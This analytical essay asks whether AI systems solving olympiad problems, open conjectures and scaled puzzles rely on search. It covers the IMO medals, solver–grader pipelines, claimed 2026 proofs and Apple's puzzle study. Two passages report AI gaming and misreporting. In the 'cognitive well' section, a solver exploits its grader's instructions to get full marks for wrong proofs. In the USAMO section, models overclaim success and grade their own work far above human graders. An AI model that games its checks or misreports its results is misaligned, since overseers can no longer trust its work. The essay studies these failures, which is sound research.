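Neither company disclosed much about its method at the time. Wei credited general-purpose reinforcement learning and greater test-time compute, and his colleague Noam Brown said that OpenAI had not built the model specifically for the IMO and that it could think for hours. According to Pakistan Today's *Google and OpenAI AI models reach gold level scores at math olympiad*, OpenAI's model explored many lines of reasoning at once. Google used an advanced version of Deep Think, a mode in which Gemini explores several possible solutions in parallel and combines them before answering. Google also gave Gemini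 a collection of good solutions to other problems and general hints on approaching IMO questions.

According to these accounts, neither medal came from a single train of thought that went straight from question to proof. But neither company described anything like AlphaProof's tree search, in which a program outside the network decides which step to explore next.

Wei also said that proofs several pages long are hard to verify, so OpenAI had to go beyond training with clear-cut, verifiable rewards. He did not say what OpenAI used instead, which leaves a gap in the evidence. The model may have learned from a grader that scored its reasoning in some detail, and such a grader would have partly filled the same role as AlphaProof's value estimates.

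The companies also had their proofs marked in different ways. OpenAI asked three former IMO medallists to grade each proof independently and finalized the scores once they all agreed. Axios' *Google and OpenAI are vying for top AI mathlete* (2025) reported that OpenAI had not entered the competition, whereas the IMO had certified Google's results. Gregor Dolinar, the IMO's president, confirmed Google's 35 points and said that the graders found most of the solutions easy to follow.

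Some people involved in the event objected to calling any of this official. *a brief perspective from an imo coordinator* describes company representatives walking around the closing party with laptops and asking for verdicts on the spot. Coordinators, who mark the contestants' scripts, normally use confidential marking schemes and discuss their marks with each other and with the team leaders. No formal rules covered AI entries. Another account of the event, *IMO 2025* (2025), called claims of official grading "misrepresentations at best". Scientific American's *AI Took on the Math Olympiad—But Mathematicians Aren’t Impressed* described both medals as unofficial.

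These objections concern how the results were certified more than the mathematics. Both companies published their proofs, and a commenter under the coordinator's post who read three of the five thought all three were valid, though OpenAI's answer to Problem 4 had long stretches that repeated themselves without making progress.

Terence Tao, a Fields Medalist, raised a doubt more relevant to search. He imagined an olympiad team whose leader gives the students several days for each question, lets them work together, submits only the best of their six answers, and quietly withdraws the team if none is good enough. Students who could not reliably win bronze under the normal rules might then reliably win gold. A leader who picks the best of six answers is doing a small search, and so is a program that picks the best of many chains of thought. Tao declined to comment on any result whose method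 the company had not disclosed in advance.

### Perfect scores in 2026

Two Chinese companies claimed full marks at the 2026 IMO in Shanghai. Chen (2026), in *RedNote’s AI model is first to achieve flawless score at maths Olympiad*, reported a score of 42 for dots-note-3.0, a language model from the social media company Xiaohongshu, known in English as RedNote. Huawei made the same claim for its system Celia. Only seven of the 666 human contestants got full marks, according to The Standard's *AI catches up with humans to score 100 at top maths contest*.

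Xiaohongshu said that it allowed no human intervention during the test and that the IMO organisers received the solutions for grading. The companies received the problems only after the contestants had finished, and had to submit their answers within a set time. Jurnalul's *Premieră mondială* (2026), a Romanian newspaper report, also states that the organisers graded both entries. But The Standard's report quotes the companies and no organiser. The public evidence for these perfect scores is therefore weaker than for Google's 35 points in 2025, which the IMO's president confirmed.

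Deedy Das, an investor at Menlo Ventures, said that he had given the same problems to four other models, from OpenAI, Anthropic, Axiom Math and Moonshot AI, and that all four scored 42. Jurnalul adds that AI agents based on Anthropic's Claude marked the answers. That makes his test much weaker evidence, because AI graders can badly misjudge proofs that other AI models wrote.

If all these scores are right, models that reason in prose can now solve a whole IMO paper. The scores are less useful for deciding whether these models need search, because the press reports describe the test conditions but not how many attempts each model made or how it chose between them.

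### Searching over whole proofs

Researchers who work with publicly available models explain their methods much more fully. *Escaping the Cognitive Well* (Dang, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) reports that these models could not reliably solve difficult mathematics problems with a single request and answer. The usual remedy is a loop in which a solver writes a proof, a grader lists its faults, and the solver tries again using that list. The same model usually fills both roles, with different instructions for each.

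The loops can become very large. In 2025, Huang and Yang's set-up reached gold-medal level on that year's problems. Each run took about 20 rounds, and the set-up could restart up to 100 times on one problem, so a single problem could take thousands of calls. DeepSeekMath-V2, a specialised model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, reached the same level with a limit of 64,000 calls and 8 billion tokens per problem. Dang and colleagues put the cost of that at about $3,000.

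Most of the difficulty is in telling good proofs from bad ones. Suppose 5% of a solver's proofs are correct, and the grader passes all of these but also 10% of the wrong ones. Then only about a third of the proofs it passes will be correct (0.05 / (0.05 + 0.095) ≈ 0.34). Requiring three passes raises the share to 98% if the grader's mistakes are independent. But a grader that overlooks a flaw once will often overlook it again, especially if it is a copy of the model that wrote the proof.

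Dang and colleagues named the worst version of this the "cognitive well", in which the solver repeatedly fixes whatever the grader flags until it has a proof that looks finished but is still wrong. On a benchmark of 30 hard olympiad-style problems, Huang and Yang's pipeline produced proofs for 28 problems, and its own grader gave each of these proofs full marks in five separate calls. Most of them were completely wrong. Dang and colleagues found that the solver was exploiting a loophole in the grader's instructions.

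Their own pipeline runs only four solvers at a time. When progress stalls, it picks out the unproved claims that the proofs depend on and gives each claim, along with its negation, to fresh copies of the model that aren't shown the failed proofs. The solver can use the claim if a copy proves it, and has good reason to drop the whole approach if a copy proves the negation. This is a little like how AlphaProof splits a goal, except that the model chooses where to split.

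The table gives the results on the same 30 problems.

| System | Score | Cost per problem |
|---|---|---|
| Huang and Yang's pipeline, using Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24% | More than $300 |
| DeepSeekMath-V2 | 61.9% | Up to $3,000 |
| Gemini Deep Think, gold-medal version | 65% | Undisclosed |
| Pipeline of Dang and colleagues, using Gemini 3.0 Pro | 67.1% | About $31 |

The newer model accounts for part of the difference between the first and last rows. But when both pipelines used Gemini 2.5 Pro, human graders gave the newer one more than twice the score of Huang and Yang's, and it cost about a tenth as much to run. Organising the search well seems to help much more than making it larger.

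MiniMax's *MaxProof* also describes a search built around a model. The search is evolutionary, meaning it keeps the better proofs from each round, as judged by a trained verifier, and builds new ones from them. With it, the company's M3 model exceeded the human gold threshold on the 2025 IMO problems.

These pipelines are outer frameworks, since a program outside the model controls how many proofs to write, which ones to keep and when to stop. They provide some support for Yudkowsky's expectation that a prover would need such a framework. But he had AlphaZero in mind, and a solver–grader loop does much less than AlphaZero. AlphaProof's program chooses between individual steps, while a solver–grader loop handles only whole proofs, and the model picks every step within them on its own.

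As a rough calculation, suppose a proof takes 30 steps, with ten plausible choices at each. That makes 10³⁰ possible proofs. A blind search with 64,000 attempts could not cover even the 100,000 possible sequences for the first five steps. So the pipeline can't be doing most of the searching. The model must already have narrowed the possibilities enormously, either through its own search or through patterns it learned in training.

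### What happened in competitive programming

OpenAI tried both approaches on the same programming contest, which allows a more direct comparison. *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (OpenAI, 2025) describes how the company entered a system named o1-ioi in the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI), the programming counterpart of the IMO. The system was a version of o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model, with extra training in programming and a selection procedure that people designed for this contest.

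For each part of a problem, o1-ioi wrote 10,000 candidate programs. A selection procedure ran them on test inputs the model had written, grouped programs with the same outputs, and ranked the groups to choose the 50 submissions allowed per problem. This earned 213 points and put the system in the 49th percentile of contestants. When OpenAI relaxed the rules to allow 10,000 submissions per problem, the score rose to 362, enough for gold, so the model could write winning programs that the procedure had failed to select.

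The later model o3 scored about 396 on the same problems, with only 50 submissions per problem and none of the hand-built strategy. This is probably the clearest case in which better training replaced an outer framework, though some of the framework remained. OpenAI still generated 1,024 programs for each problem and submitted the 50 on which the model had used the most test-time compute, a selection rule that requires no knowledge of programming.

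OpenAI also noticed that o3 had started to check its own work. On some problems, it wrote a slow program that tried every possibility, then compared that program's answers with those of the fast program intended for submission. Some of the checking that o1-ioi's designers had put outside the model had moved into o3's chain of thought, where it is still a form of generating and testing options.

The same mixture appeared at the 2025 World Finals of the International Collegiate Programming Contest (ICPC), where university teams had five hours to solve 12 problems. OpenAI reported that its models solved all 12, and Google DeepMind reported that a version of Gemini 2.5 Deep Think solved ten. The best human team solved 11. Both companies still selected from several candidate solutions. OpenAI had GPT-5 and an experimental model write programs, and the experimental model chose which to submit.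 DeepMind used several copies of Gemini that proposed solutions, tested them and improved on each other's attempts.

### The bet between Christiano and Yudkowsky

In November 2021, Paul Christiano and Yudkowsky publicly forecast whether an AI would win gold at one of the four olympiads from 2022 to 2025. Christiano put the chance at under 8%, and Yudkowsky put it at over 16%. Christiano also gave a 4% chance that an AI would solve the hardest problem at one of them. He set out the terms of their bet early the next year in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*.

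Christiano proposed to keep score in bits, which measure how much better one forecast did than the other, and no money was involved. If an AI won gold, Yudkowsky would gain log₂(16/8), which is 1 bit. If none did, Christiano would gain log₂(92/84), or about an eighth of a bit, because both had considered that outcome likely.

Yudkowsky won. A comment under the post reports that a prediction market on the question resolved to yes and that Christiano confirmed the result. The outcome was different for the hardest problem. Christiano's formula for choosing it usually picked Problem 6, but picked Problem 3 when that was combinatorics and Problem 6 was algebra. This happened in 2024, so Problem 6, which AlphaProof solved and almost every contestant failed, did not count. In 2025 the formula picked Problem 6, which neither Google's nor OpenAI's model solved.

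Christiano expected that losing the bet would raise his probability of transformative AI by 2040 from 25% to perhaps 40%, and his probability of a "hard takeoff", a very sudden rise in what AI can do, from 30% to 50%. But he warned that the bet "doesn't bear that much on deep facts about intelligence", because he believed he and Yudkowsky were hopeful about similar methods for proving theorems. The bet mostly tested his intuition about a field he had never worked in.

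That warning also applies to the dispute about search. The bet was about whether a machine would win gold, and it would have resolved the same way if a faster AlphaProof had done it. One commenter, who won a high silver medal at the 2016 IMO, pointed out that a dedicated program might have scored 35 on the 2015 paper without coming close to solving its hard combinatorics problem. Yudkowsky deserves credit for the better forecast, but his success doesn't make his account of how such a machine would think any more likely.

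### What a marker can see

The move from AlphaProof to prose models shows that a system can reach gold-medal level without a program that branches over individual proof steps and uses a value estimate to decide which branch to follow. The best evidence comes from the solver–grader pipelines, whose methods are public, whereas for the 2025 medals we have only what OpenAI and Google chose to say. Every prose system whose method is public still searches, in that it makes several attempts and selects among them, and a model may also try out and reject ideas within a single attempt.

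We can't tell from Olympiad scores whether solving hard problems requires consequentialist thinking. In the discussion under *a brief perspective from an imo coordinator*, readers compared the two companies' proofs for Problem 1 of the 2025 IMO. OpenAI's model took the route most people would take, while Google's found a less obvious one with a neater ending. One reader was impressed but a little suspicious, since Google's model might have seen an almost identical problem in training. A proof leaves out the dead ends, so we can't tell from the proof or its seven points whether the model had.

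## Whether the solved problems were new enough to require general search

The reader who suspected that Problem 1 was in the training data of Google's model was worried about contamination, which happens when a test's questions or solutions appear in a model's training data, so that the test measures recall. Fresh questions avoid contamination, but a new question can still have an answer that closely follows a familiar one. The claim of 2021–2022 was about problems too new to solve by adapting familiar answers, so whether a solved problem tests that claim depends on how new the problem is and in what way.

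### Four ways a problem can be new

The mildest kind of novelty is a new wording. For example, the puzzle of getting from 1 to 11 by doubling or adding 3 can be reworded as a puzzle about beans. A jar starts with one bean, every minute you either double the beans or add three, and you have to finish with exactly 11. Both puzzles are solved by adding 3, doubling, and adding 3 again, so anyone who remembers the answer to the number puzzle can reuse it.

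Other problems need a new combination of known techniques. One example is proving that some number written entirely with 1s is a multiple of 17. Division by 17 leaves only 17 possible remainders, so two of the first 18 such numbers (1, 11, 111 and so on) must have the same remainder. Subtracting the smaller from the larger gives a multiple of 17 that consists of 1s followed by zeros. Since 17 shares no factor with 10, the number is still a multiple of 17 without the zeros. Counting remainders and cancelling tens are both textbook techniques, but the solver has to think of combining them.

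A new technique is rarer. In 1891 Georg Cantor published an argument showing that no list, even an infinite one, contains every decimal between 0 and 1. Given any list, you build a number that differs from the first entry in its first digit, from the second entry in its second digit, and so on, so it can't be anywhere on the list. The standard methods of the time were unlikely to lead anyone to this argument, and mathematicians have reused it ever since. The distinction between this kind and the previous one is blurred, though, because most new techniques look like combinations of older ones when broken down far enough.

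A problem can also come from a domain in which the solver has had no practice, as if someone trained only on proofs had to develop a vaccine. The word "general" in "general search" refers to problems of this kind. In the 2021 transcript, Ngo and Yudkowsky disagreed about whether a system could have just a little skill at causing things in the world. Yudkowsky replied that asking the 16th century for one mRNA vaccine isn't much different from asking for a hundred million of them. He meant that what matters is which abilities a task requires, however little it uses them. By the same reasoning, one clear case of a new technique would be more informative than a thousand reworded puzzles.

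Yudkowsky's test for shallow patterns was to give a system an example mildly outside its training data and see whether it failed. Emily Riehl, a mathematician at Johns Hopkins University, described what looks like such a failure in Scientific American in 2025. She had asked several models about idempotents, which are operations that have no further effect when repeated. Every model assumed that the theory of idempotents works the same way in weak infinite-dimensional categories, a subject close to her research, as in ordinary categories. Experts know that it doesn't. The models had apparently learned a pattern and applied it where it doesn't hold.

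A failure like this is fairly easy to interpret, but the significance of a success depends on how far the example was outside the system's training data. That is a good reason to consider the evidence in order of increasing novelty.

### Proofs at the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad

Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues (2025), in *Proof or Bluff?*, gave eleven reasoning models the six problems of the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad (USAMO), which is similar to the IMO in difficulty and has the same format. They began testing within hours of the problems' release, so the first models they tested could not have trained on the solutions. They asked for full proofs because most benchmarks check only the final answer, which a model can reach through bad reasoning. Even FrontierMath, a benchmark of much harder problems kept private to prevent leaks, grades only final answers.

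Each model tried each problem four times. The four graders had all been on a national IMO team or reached the last stage of selection for one. Two of them independently marked every solution out of 7, using marking schemes they had written themselves because the USAMO doesn't publish any.

The version of DeepSeek-R1 released in May 2025 had the best average, 12.6 points out of 42, or 30%. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro averaged 10.3, and OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini averaged 9.1 and 8.0. The other seven models averaged 2 points or fewer, and only one of their 168 solutions, from xAI's Grok 3, earned full marks. The stronger models got most of their points on the two easiest problems.

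Many of the errors look like the result of shallow pattern-matching. Models checked a few small cases and asserted without proof that the pattern always held. Gemini 2.5 Pro cited theorems that the graders could not find. QwQ, another model, correctly worked out that the answer to one problem was "all even numbers", then gave 2 as its final answer. Petrov and colleagues blamed this on training that rewards a single boxed answer. Models also nearly always claimed success, whereas human contestants usually know when they haven't solved a problem. o3-mini gave its own solutions 19.5 points, compared with 0.9 from the human graders.

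Many of these models used the same wrong strategy in all four attempts. This is the finding most relevant to search, because a system that generates and compares options should try something else when its approach fails. Google's Flash-Thinking did try different strategies, but it explored each too briefly to make progress.

These models therefore failed Yudkowsky's test, but the test differed in two ways from the AIME, the qualifying contest on which such models did well. Its problems were harder, and they required proofs, while the models had mostly trained on short answers. A model might have the right ideas and still be bad at writing a complete argument.

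Scores rose quickly afterwards. The May version of DeepSeek-R1 averaged more than ten points above the original, which had averaged 2.0. Better skill seems a likelier explanation than contamination, which is possible because the May version came out about two months after the contest. Solutions to all six problems were public by then, but the model's gains came almost entirely on the two easiest. Also in May, Google announced that Gemini's Deep Think mode had solved Problem 2, on which no model in the study had averaged more than half a point.

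### Five accessible problems and one very hard one

*We didn't learn much from the IMO* (2025), by Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, argues that the gold medals Google's and OpenAI's models won that July showed little new ability. It uses difficulty ratings by Evan Chen, a coach of the US team. Chen rated the five solved problems 5, 20, 25, 15 and 15, and the USAMO problem that Deep Think had already solved 30. He rated Problem 6 50, a rating he had given to only two other IMO problems since 2000. No problem was rated between 25 and 50, so the contest could not show where the models' limit was.

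The proofs support this reading. Problem 3 was about a function with a certain divisibility property, and substituting prime numbers mostly solves it. Both companies' models did this, as people do. Problem 1 asked about covering a triangle of dots with straight lines. A person can see that, for any triangle above a certain size, one line must run along a side, and that removing it leaves a smaller version of the same problem, but the models needed paragraphs of algebra for this step.

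No language model found the right answer to Problem 6, which asks for the smallest number of rectangular tiles that can cover a 2025 × 2025 grid so that every row and every column has exactly one uncovered square. The answer is 2,112, and the solver also has to prove that no smaller number works. The most obvious arrangement leaves the diagonal uncovered and puts a strip on each side of the gap in every row, which takes 4,048 tiles. On a 4 × 4 grid, that arrangement needs 6 tiles, but a pinwheel with one 2 × 2 tile in the middle and four 1 × 2 tiles around it needs only 5. A more elaborate version of the pinwheel brings the full grid down to 2,112.

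Epoch AI's preview of the contest divided the difficulty of the hardest problems into abstraction (deriving general truths), creativity (coming up with something new) and depth (the number of steps). Problem 6 needs a lot of all three, but not every hard problem does. The hardest problem AlphaProof solved in 2024 had a difficulty rating of 40, and the organisers' guide gives seven solutions to it. AlphaProof's proof resembles none of them. It applies the given property repeatedly in a long, tedious analysis of cases, without building up the abstract facts a person would use. So a problem that almost every contestant fails may still need no new idea if the solver can search deeply enough.

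Knowing relevant theory isn't enough either. One of the harder USAMO problems was related to Gabriel graphs, a topic the organisers probably didn't expect contestants to know. Several models recognised the connection but still couldn't solve the problem.

Epoch AI did credit the gold-medal models with greater reliability, because each wrote five proofs without gaps and was allowed only one submission per problem. If the perfect scores that companies claimed at the 2026 IMO are right, models are no longer limited to the first five problems.

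### Open problems in 2026

An open problem has no published solution to copy, so it is a better test of novelty than any competition problem. In the autumn of 2026, AI systems produced or helped to produce proofs for several famous open problems. Tristan Buckmaster of New York University, who studies fluid equations, and Levent Alpöge of the AI company Anthropic were the two mathematicians involved in some of this work. The Hindustan Times articles *Prime-number puzzle & fluid equations* and *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* and Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* describe the main results. The table lists these results and how far each had been checked, according to the latest reports.

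| Problem | Claim | State of checking |
|---|---|---|
| Navier–Stokes equations, with an outside force | OpenAI's model proved that a fluid starting at rest can reach infinite speed in a finite time | The Lean proof compiles, and the Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers a $1 million prize, is reviewing the result |
| Navier–Stokes equations, with no outside force | Buckmaster and Alpöge, with help from AI, proved that this can happen without any push | Nobody outside can fully check it until the pair release a missing data file |
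| Kakeya conjecture | OpenAI's model extended a result about turning a thin needle in a small space from three dimensions to any number | OpenAI published the model's output for experts to study |
| Exponential Time Hypothesis | OpenAI's model disproved a widely assumed limit on how fast algorithms can solve a certain problem | OpenAI published the model's output for experts to study |
| Yang–Mills existence | OpenAI's model proved that the equations behind three of the four fundamental forces are mathematically sound | Five physicists on a committee that OpenAI convened accepted it on 10 November |
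| Riemann hypothesis | Alpöge, working with Anthropic's model Claude, proved a conjecture of 1859 about how prime numbers are spread | The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it on 21 November |

OpenAI has disclosed the most about the first of these. The official Navier–Stokes problem has four versions, and The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes its Navier-Stokes proof* reports that the company claimed to have solved the two in which solutions to the equations break down. The effort began on 1 September 2026, when OpenAI heard rumours that someone had solved two of the Clay institute's Millennium Prize Problems. It then set an unreleased model to work on all six that remained open. According to International Business Times' *OpenAI Says AI Agents Solved $1M Navier-Stokes Math Problem In 88 Hours*, nearly 100 copies of the model first spent about 50 hours on the Euler equations, which describe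 fluids without friction. Then about 10,000 copies worked on Navier–Stokes for 88 hours, exchanging 2.7 million messages and writing around 130 billion tokens, or roughly 13 million each. NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026) estimates that this would have cost between $6 million and $10 million at OpenAI's public prices.

Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) said the proof, if it holds up, was by a significant margin the most important an AI model had found. The mathematicians NPR spoke to mostly believe it holds up, because the Lean version compiles. But a team led by Anders Hansen at the University of Cambridge found that the Lean code and the 166-page paper contain different arguments. Hansen thinks the code solves the problem, and OpenAI says its model may have found two proofs.

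### A hint as a form of contamination

Even an open problem may be contaminated by unpublished work. Buckmaster and Alpöge had worked for nearly a year on closely related questions and kept their drafts in Codex, OpenAI's coding tool. Buckmaster believes that OpenAI learned of their approach. OpenAI denies that its staff or its model saw any of the work before the pair released it. The Pioneer's *OpenAI says its AI has solved the Navier-Stokes Millennium Prize problem* (2026) reported that the company at first said it could not rule out that anonymised data from the pair's use of its products had helped improve its models. OpenAI later said an internal investigation had confirmed that their prompts could not have influenced the system, even through training, but outsiders cannot check this.

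The pair had been working on the Euler equations with an outside force, so a leak would not have given OpenAI's model the finished proof. But it might have provided a promising approach, and choosing an approach is one of the hardest parts of the search. An ordinary contamination check looks for the question or its answer in the training data, so it would miss such a hint.

The rumours were a small hint too. OpenAI learned from them that some of these problems were probably within reach, which is useful to know before spending millions of dollars on them. But they didn't make the model's success certain. Noam Brown of OpenAI said the company hadn't expected it to solve any of the six.

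### How much the Riemann proof settles

The Riemann hypothesis says that the zeros of a function called zeta, meaning the inputs for which it equals zero, all lie on a single vertical line in the plane of complex numbers, apart from some well-understood exceptions. If this is true, the number of primes below any given number stays as close as possible to a known estimate. Mathematicians had checked by computer that trillions of zeros lie on the line, and in 1914 G. H. Hardy proved that infinitely many do, but neither result rules out other exceptions.

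Alpöge released his proof on 20 November as a Lean library of 17 million lines. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) describes four checks. The first confirmed that the hypothesis is stated correctly in Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics. Dozens of people then compiled the code without errors. Two independent tools confirmed that the theorem the code proves is exactly Mathlib's statement, and several proof checkers, written in different programming languages, accepted the proof. Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo repeated the checks and also found no errors, according to Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* (2026).

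This makes it very likely that the proof is correct, but nobody has read all of it. Alpöge says he does not yet understand every argument in it. The Clay institute will consider a prize only after a solution has been in print for two years and mathematicians generally accept it.

The proof is also weaker evidence about what a model can do alone. Alpöge worked with Claude for about six weeks and steered it towards certain approaches, though he wrote that Claude "far outpaced" him near the end, as quoted in Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). HeadTopics' *リーマン予想の証明をClaudeと共同で完成、Leanで検証完了* (2026), a Japanese summary of his note, dates the breakthrough to 15 November, when he and Claude combined several existing methods and Claude suggested important ideas. HeadTopics is a news aggregator, so this account needs confirming.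 If it is right, the most famous of these proofs relies on a new combination of existing methods, at least at its turning point.

Yudkowsky thought a "shallow mind" might manage machine-readable proofs that were slightly out of human reach. Alpöge's library is machine-readable, but mathematicians had been unable to solve the problem since 1859, so it seems more than slightly out of reach.

### Known techniques and the search for the right ones

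Mathematicians had objected in 2025 that olympiad medals are little evidence of research ability. Riehl pointed out that a research problem may take nine years, compared with nine hours for the contest. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London recalled that when he arrived at Cambridge as an undergraduate with an IMO gold medal, he could not help any of the research mathematicians there. Contest problems must have solutions that a well-prepared teenager can find in an afternoon, so contestants succeed mostly by applying known techniques quickly.

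The objection was right about the 2025 gold medals, and Epoch AI's analysis supports it, but it has not held up as a forecast about the models. A little over a year after those medals, AI systems were proving theorems that specialists had failed to prove for decades.

A narrower claim still holds, that the models succeed where people have already supplied most of the ideas. Martin Hairer, a mathematician at EPFL in Lausanne, said everyone agreed that Navier–Stokes would be the next Millennium problem to be solved. The Yang–Mills proof builds on techniques that Tadeusz Balaban of Rutgers University developed in the 1980s. Edward Witten, who helped write the official statement of that problem, saw no obvious obstacle in Balaban's programme, though he found it very complex, and believes that ten mathematicians like Balaban would have finished it by the 1990s.

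Sophia Chen of *Wired*, quoted in The Week's *Proof*, complained that OpenAI had "approached the proof with brute force". That criticism is fair if the aim is human understanding, but it doesn't show that the model avoided search. Knowing every technique in a field doesn't tell you which to use, in what order or on which part of the problem. If Witten is right, the techniques for Yang–Mills had been available for decades, but nobody had done enough skilled work to put them together. The model couldn't have solved the problem by recall alone, because no finished proof existed.

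This gives some support to the first half of the 2021–2022 claim. Thousands of copies of a model produced the Navier–Stokes proof by trying things and exchanging results for more than three days, and it would be strange to call that answering from memory. It is less clear whether the search was general, because most of the new proofs look rather like what Yudkowsky's "shallow mind" might produce, even if the models don't fit that description.

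Failures would help locate the boundary, but companies say much less about them. OpenAI's September effort is a partial exception. It used about 300 billion tokens across all its target problems, and the only Millennium problem OpenAI announced as solved was the one mathematicians had expected to be solved next, as the narrower objection would lead us to expect. The Riemann proof two months later fits that objection less well, because the known partial results do not seem to have brought mathematicians close to a proof.

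### New techniques and new domains

Reasoning models can now handle new wordings and new combinations of known techniques, including combinations that the best specialists had missed. It is uncertain whether they have produced a new technique on the scale of Cantor's. The Navier–Stokes paper may contain one, but Javier Gómez-Serrano of Brown University told NPR that it doesn't explain which parts are important and which are routine, and until someone works that out, nobody can say how original it is. The Yang–Mills proof is 1,147 pages long, and OpenAI had not published it when its committee accepted the result. The committee relied on the Lean version and wrote that "we do not claim to fully understand" the longer text.

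All of these results are in mathematics or the theory of computation, where models have had an enormous amount of practice and a program can check every step, so none of them tests a new domain. Navier–Stokes and Yang–Mills come from physics, but the solver never has to observe a fluid or a particle. Ngo had described modelling the real world as a matter of degree, ranging from physics equations that are barely separable from mathematics to people running around in physical bodies. These problems are at the mathematical end, far from the nanotechnology Yudkowsky had in mind.

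The unsolved half of the Yang–Mills problem may be the best available test of whether a model can find a new technique. The task is to prove that the theory predicts no massless particles, a property physicists call the mass gap. Witten thinks there is nothing like Balaban's work to build on, and he guesses that a proof is "pretty far off". If a model finds one soon, it will be much harder to argue that people had already supplied the ideas.

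## Puzzle experiments in which reasoning models fail as size grows

A program can generate a puzzle of any size under the same rules and check every move of the answer, so researchers can find the size at which a model starts to fail. They can't do this with an open problem, because it comes in only one size. If a model solves small puzzles but fails on larger ones, it may be relying on memorised patterns.

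Researchers at Apple ran the best-known experiment of this kind. *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, June 2025) reported that reasoning models fail completely on puzzles beyond a certain size, even with plenty of their token budget left. Some readers took this as proof that the models cannot reason, and others blamed the design of the experiment.

### Apple's four puzzles

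Shojaee and colleagues used puzzles because they distrusted results from mathematics contests. People did better on the 2025 AIME than on the 2024 one, while models did worse, possibly because the 2024 problems were in the models' training data. The table shows the four puzzles and roughly the size at which the reasoning models stopped solving each one.

| Puzzle | Task | Fewest moves | Where the models failed |
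|---|---|---|---|
| Tower of Hanoi | Move *n* disks from the first of three pegs to the third, one at a time, never placing a larger disk on a smaller one | 2ⁿ − 1 | About 8 disks (255 moves) |
| Checker Jumping | Swap *n* red and *n* blue checkers in a row with one empty space, by sliding or jumping forwards | (*n* + 1)² − 1 | About 4 of each colour (24 moves) |
| River Crossing | Ferry *n* actors and their *n* agents across a river, never leaving an actor with someone else's agent unless their own is there | 11 for three pairs | About 3 pairs |
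| Blocks World | Rearrange stacks of blocks into a given order, moving only the top block of a stack | Grows roughly in line with *n* | By 30 blocks |

The team mainly compared models with and without reasoning. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet can run either way, and DeepSeek-R1 has a non-reasoning counterpart, DeepSeek-V3. The team also tested OpenAI's o3-mini and a smaller version of R1. Each model made 25 attempts at each puzzle size, and the Claude and DeepSeek models could write up to 64,000 tokens per attempt.

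The ordinary models matched or beat the reasoning models on the smallest puzzles and used fewer tokens. The reasoning models did better on medium-sized puzzles, and both kinds of model scored zero on large ones.

The reasoning models wrote more as the puzzles grew, but then wrote less as they approached the size at which they failed, even though they had most of their budget left. This decline was strongest in o3-mini and weaker in Claude. When Shojaee and colleagues put an algorithm for solving the puzzle in the prompt, the models still failed at about the same sizes.

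### Objections to the experiment, and what replications found

*The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025), a short reply that Lawsen says Claude Opus mostly wrote, argued that the experiment measured limits on output length. A Hanoi move takes about ten tokens, so a 13-disk answer would need about 82,000, more than the models could write. But an 8-disk answer needs only about 2,600, and Lawsen conceded that the models failed well before reaching the limit. He suggested that they cut long answers short even when they had room to continue. One model had written that it would stop "to avoid making this too long".

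That can't be the whole explanation, because the models usually made an illegal or wrong move long before they stopped. With 8 disks, the first mistake came around move 40 or 50 of 255. In *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025) tested the objection directly by asking Gemini 2.5 Pro for only a few moves at a time and restarting it from the position it had reached. It still failed at around 8 disks. Two copies of the model taking turns did worse. They began to struggle at 4 disks and often moved back and forth between legal positions without making progress.

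Lawsen's objection to the river puzzle was more damaging. The puzzle has no solution for six or more pairs when the boat holds three, yet Shojaee and colleagues at Apple had counted these cases as failures. They removed the cases from a revised version of the paper, and pointed out that the models they tested had already failed with three pairs.

When Dellibarda Varela and colleagues tested only solvable cases, Gemini 2.5 Pro succeeded with as many as 100 pairs and a boat for four. The puzzle is easy with a boat that size, because one pair can repeatedly take another across and return alone, until everyone is over after 197 crossings. The model had the most trouble with five pairs and a boat for three, where few solutions exist and no such routine works. So it could write out a very long answer that followed a simple pattern, but struggled when it had to search for a solution.

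Lawsen also asked several models to write a program that solves the 15-disk Hanoi puzzle instead of listing its 32,767 moves. They nearly always succeeded, in fewer than 5,000 tokens, though he ran only a few trials. Shojaee and colleagues replied that programs for these puzzles probably appear in the training data, so writing one shows little about reasoning. I think they are right, since a model could write the program from memory, but the result still shows that ignorance of the method did not cause the failures.

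The Blocks World instructions had another flaw. They asked for the fewest possible moves, but the checker accepted any valid solution, so a model that followed the instructions was attempting a much harder task than the one Apple scored. Finding a reasonably short solution is easy, but finding the shortest is NP-hard, which means nobody knows a method that is fast on every large case.

### The arithmetic of a long answer

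To move *n* disks in the Tower of Hanoi, you move the top *n* − 1 to the spare peg, move the largest disk, and then move the others on top of it. Each extra disk therefore doubles the number of moves and adds one, which gives 1, 3, 7, 15 and, in general, 2ⁿ − 1 moves for *n* disks.

Suppose a solver gets each move right with probability *p*, whatever the puzzle's size, and cannot correct a mistake. The chance of getting all 2ⁿ − 1 moves right is then *p* to the power 2ⁿ − 1.

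| Disks | Moves | Perfect answers at 99% per move | Perfect answers at 99.9% per move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 73% | 97% |
| 7 | 127 | 28% | 88% |
| 8 | 255 | 8% | 77% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 0.003% | 36% |
| 12 | 4,095 | Practically none | 1.7% |

A solver that gets each move right 99% of the time is usually right with 5 disks and usually wrong with 8, using the same method, much like the models Apple tested. Each added disk doubles the length of the answer, so making a tenth as many mistakes delays the failure by only about three disks. We should therefore expect a sharp collapse from any solver that makes occasional mistakes, whether or not it searches.

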